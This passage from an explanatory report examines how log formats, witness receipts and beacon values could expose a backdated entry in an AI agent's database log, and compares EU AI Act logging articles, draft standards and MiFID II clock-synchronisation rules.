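The last two rows assume that the entry originally had the right time. The witness misses the 14:50 change because it has no copy of the entry's hash until 15:00. The custodian already has the original record, so the altered version doesn't match it.

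Even the strictest format accepts a time that was false from the start. At 14:36:20, the recorder can still give the false time, 14:32:07, for both the action and its capture, because only 253 seconds have passed. The receipt shows only that the entry existed by 14:36:20, so it neither proves nor disproves the operator's account.

The sequence numbers may help the client. If the custodian admitted a record of the withdrawal at 14:35:02, the deletion record must have a higher number. Emirdag doesn't require action times to increase from one record to the next, so the custodian would still accept the deletion record, but an auditor would notice a deletion dated 14:32:07 after a withdrawal dated 14:35:00.

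Adding a beacon value would close much of this gap without a new format. Emirdag's records have a field for references to outside systems, which could hold the latest beacon value from drand. If the contract required a value no more than ten seconds old at admission, an auditor would notice an older one. Sharif's and Kuan's formats could also hold a beacon value if the parties agreed where to put it.

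### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An agent that maintains an ordinary database would probably fall outside this category. Three articles deal directly with logs:

| Article | Who it concerns | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system's design | It must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation |
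| 19 | The provider, who develops the system or markets it under its own name | It must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, who uses the system | It has the same duty for the logs it controls |

Other EU or national laws can change the six-month minimum, and banks keep these logs under financial services law. In the database dispute, the operator would normally be the deployer and might also be the provider.

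Article 12 mentions clock times only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These systems must record the date and time at which each use starts and ends. The article doesn't limit clock error, even for them.

None of the three articles requires hash chains, signatures or third-party timestamps. Article 15 requires protection against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, but it doesn't specifically cover an operator who rewrites its own log. A provider could apparently satisfy the logging articles with an ordinary text file that records the required events.

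Descriptions of the log formats sometimes depart from the regulation's text. Emirdag summarises Article 12 as a rule on tamper-resistant logging, which goes beyond its text. Sharif attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26, and describes a duty to follow recognised standards, which is not in the final article. He also says the logging duty takes effect in August 2026.

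The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, has postponed that date. For high-risk systems, the new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

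### European and ISO logging standards

Technical standards could specify what the Act leaves open. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing prEN 18229-1, a draft standard that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once such a standard is final and the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

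ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging by AI systems, was still a draft in 2025. Sharif incorrectly lists it as a 2023 standard on the life cycle of AI systems. ISO standards don't by themselves create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but the European standards bodies can adopt them.

A claim that a format supports these projects doesn't prove compliance. An operator should check how much clock error the final texts permit, what moment a timestamp must represent, and whether someone outside their control must hold evidence of the log.

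### How MiFID II regulates clocks

EU financial law shows that a regulation can be much more specific. Under MiFID II, the EU's rules for financial markets, trading venues and their members have to synchronise the clocks they use to record trades. The technical standard, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574, set these limits for members:

| Activity | Largest permitted difference from UTC | Timestamp precision |
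|---|---|---|
| High-frequency algorithmic trading | 100 microseconds | 1 microsecond or finer |
| Trading by voice, and some systems that need a person to respond | 1 second | 1 second or finer |
| Most other trading | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond or finer |

Trading venues had to keep their clocks accurate to within 1 millisecond, or 100 microseconds if their systems responded within a millisecond. The EU has since moved the duty to synchronise clocks into MiFIR, the regulation that accompanies MiFID II, and extended it to more kinds of firm, including some that publish trade data.

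The 2017 standard also required *traceability* to UTC. A firm had to document how its clock system worked, identify the exact point at which it applied a timestamp, show that this point stayed the same, and review the arrangement at least once a year. Sharif requires a synchronised clock and an alert when the clock drifts by more than 100 milliseconds, but no regular review.

A similar rule would have removed two sources of doubt about entry 4,217. The operator would have had to decide in advance which moment the timestamp marked, and could not have blamed a clock that was four minutes slow without admitting a breach. A one-second tolerance would be strict enough, and a well-configured NTP client can normally meet it.

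But the trading rule doesn't require anyone else to sign a firm's timestamps, because financial supervisors can inspect the firm's systems and compare its records with those of the venue and the other party to the trade. The database client usually has only the operator's log, so a contract that copied the clock rule would also need to require outside receipts.
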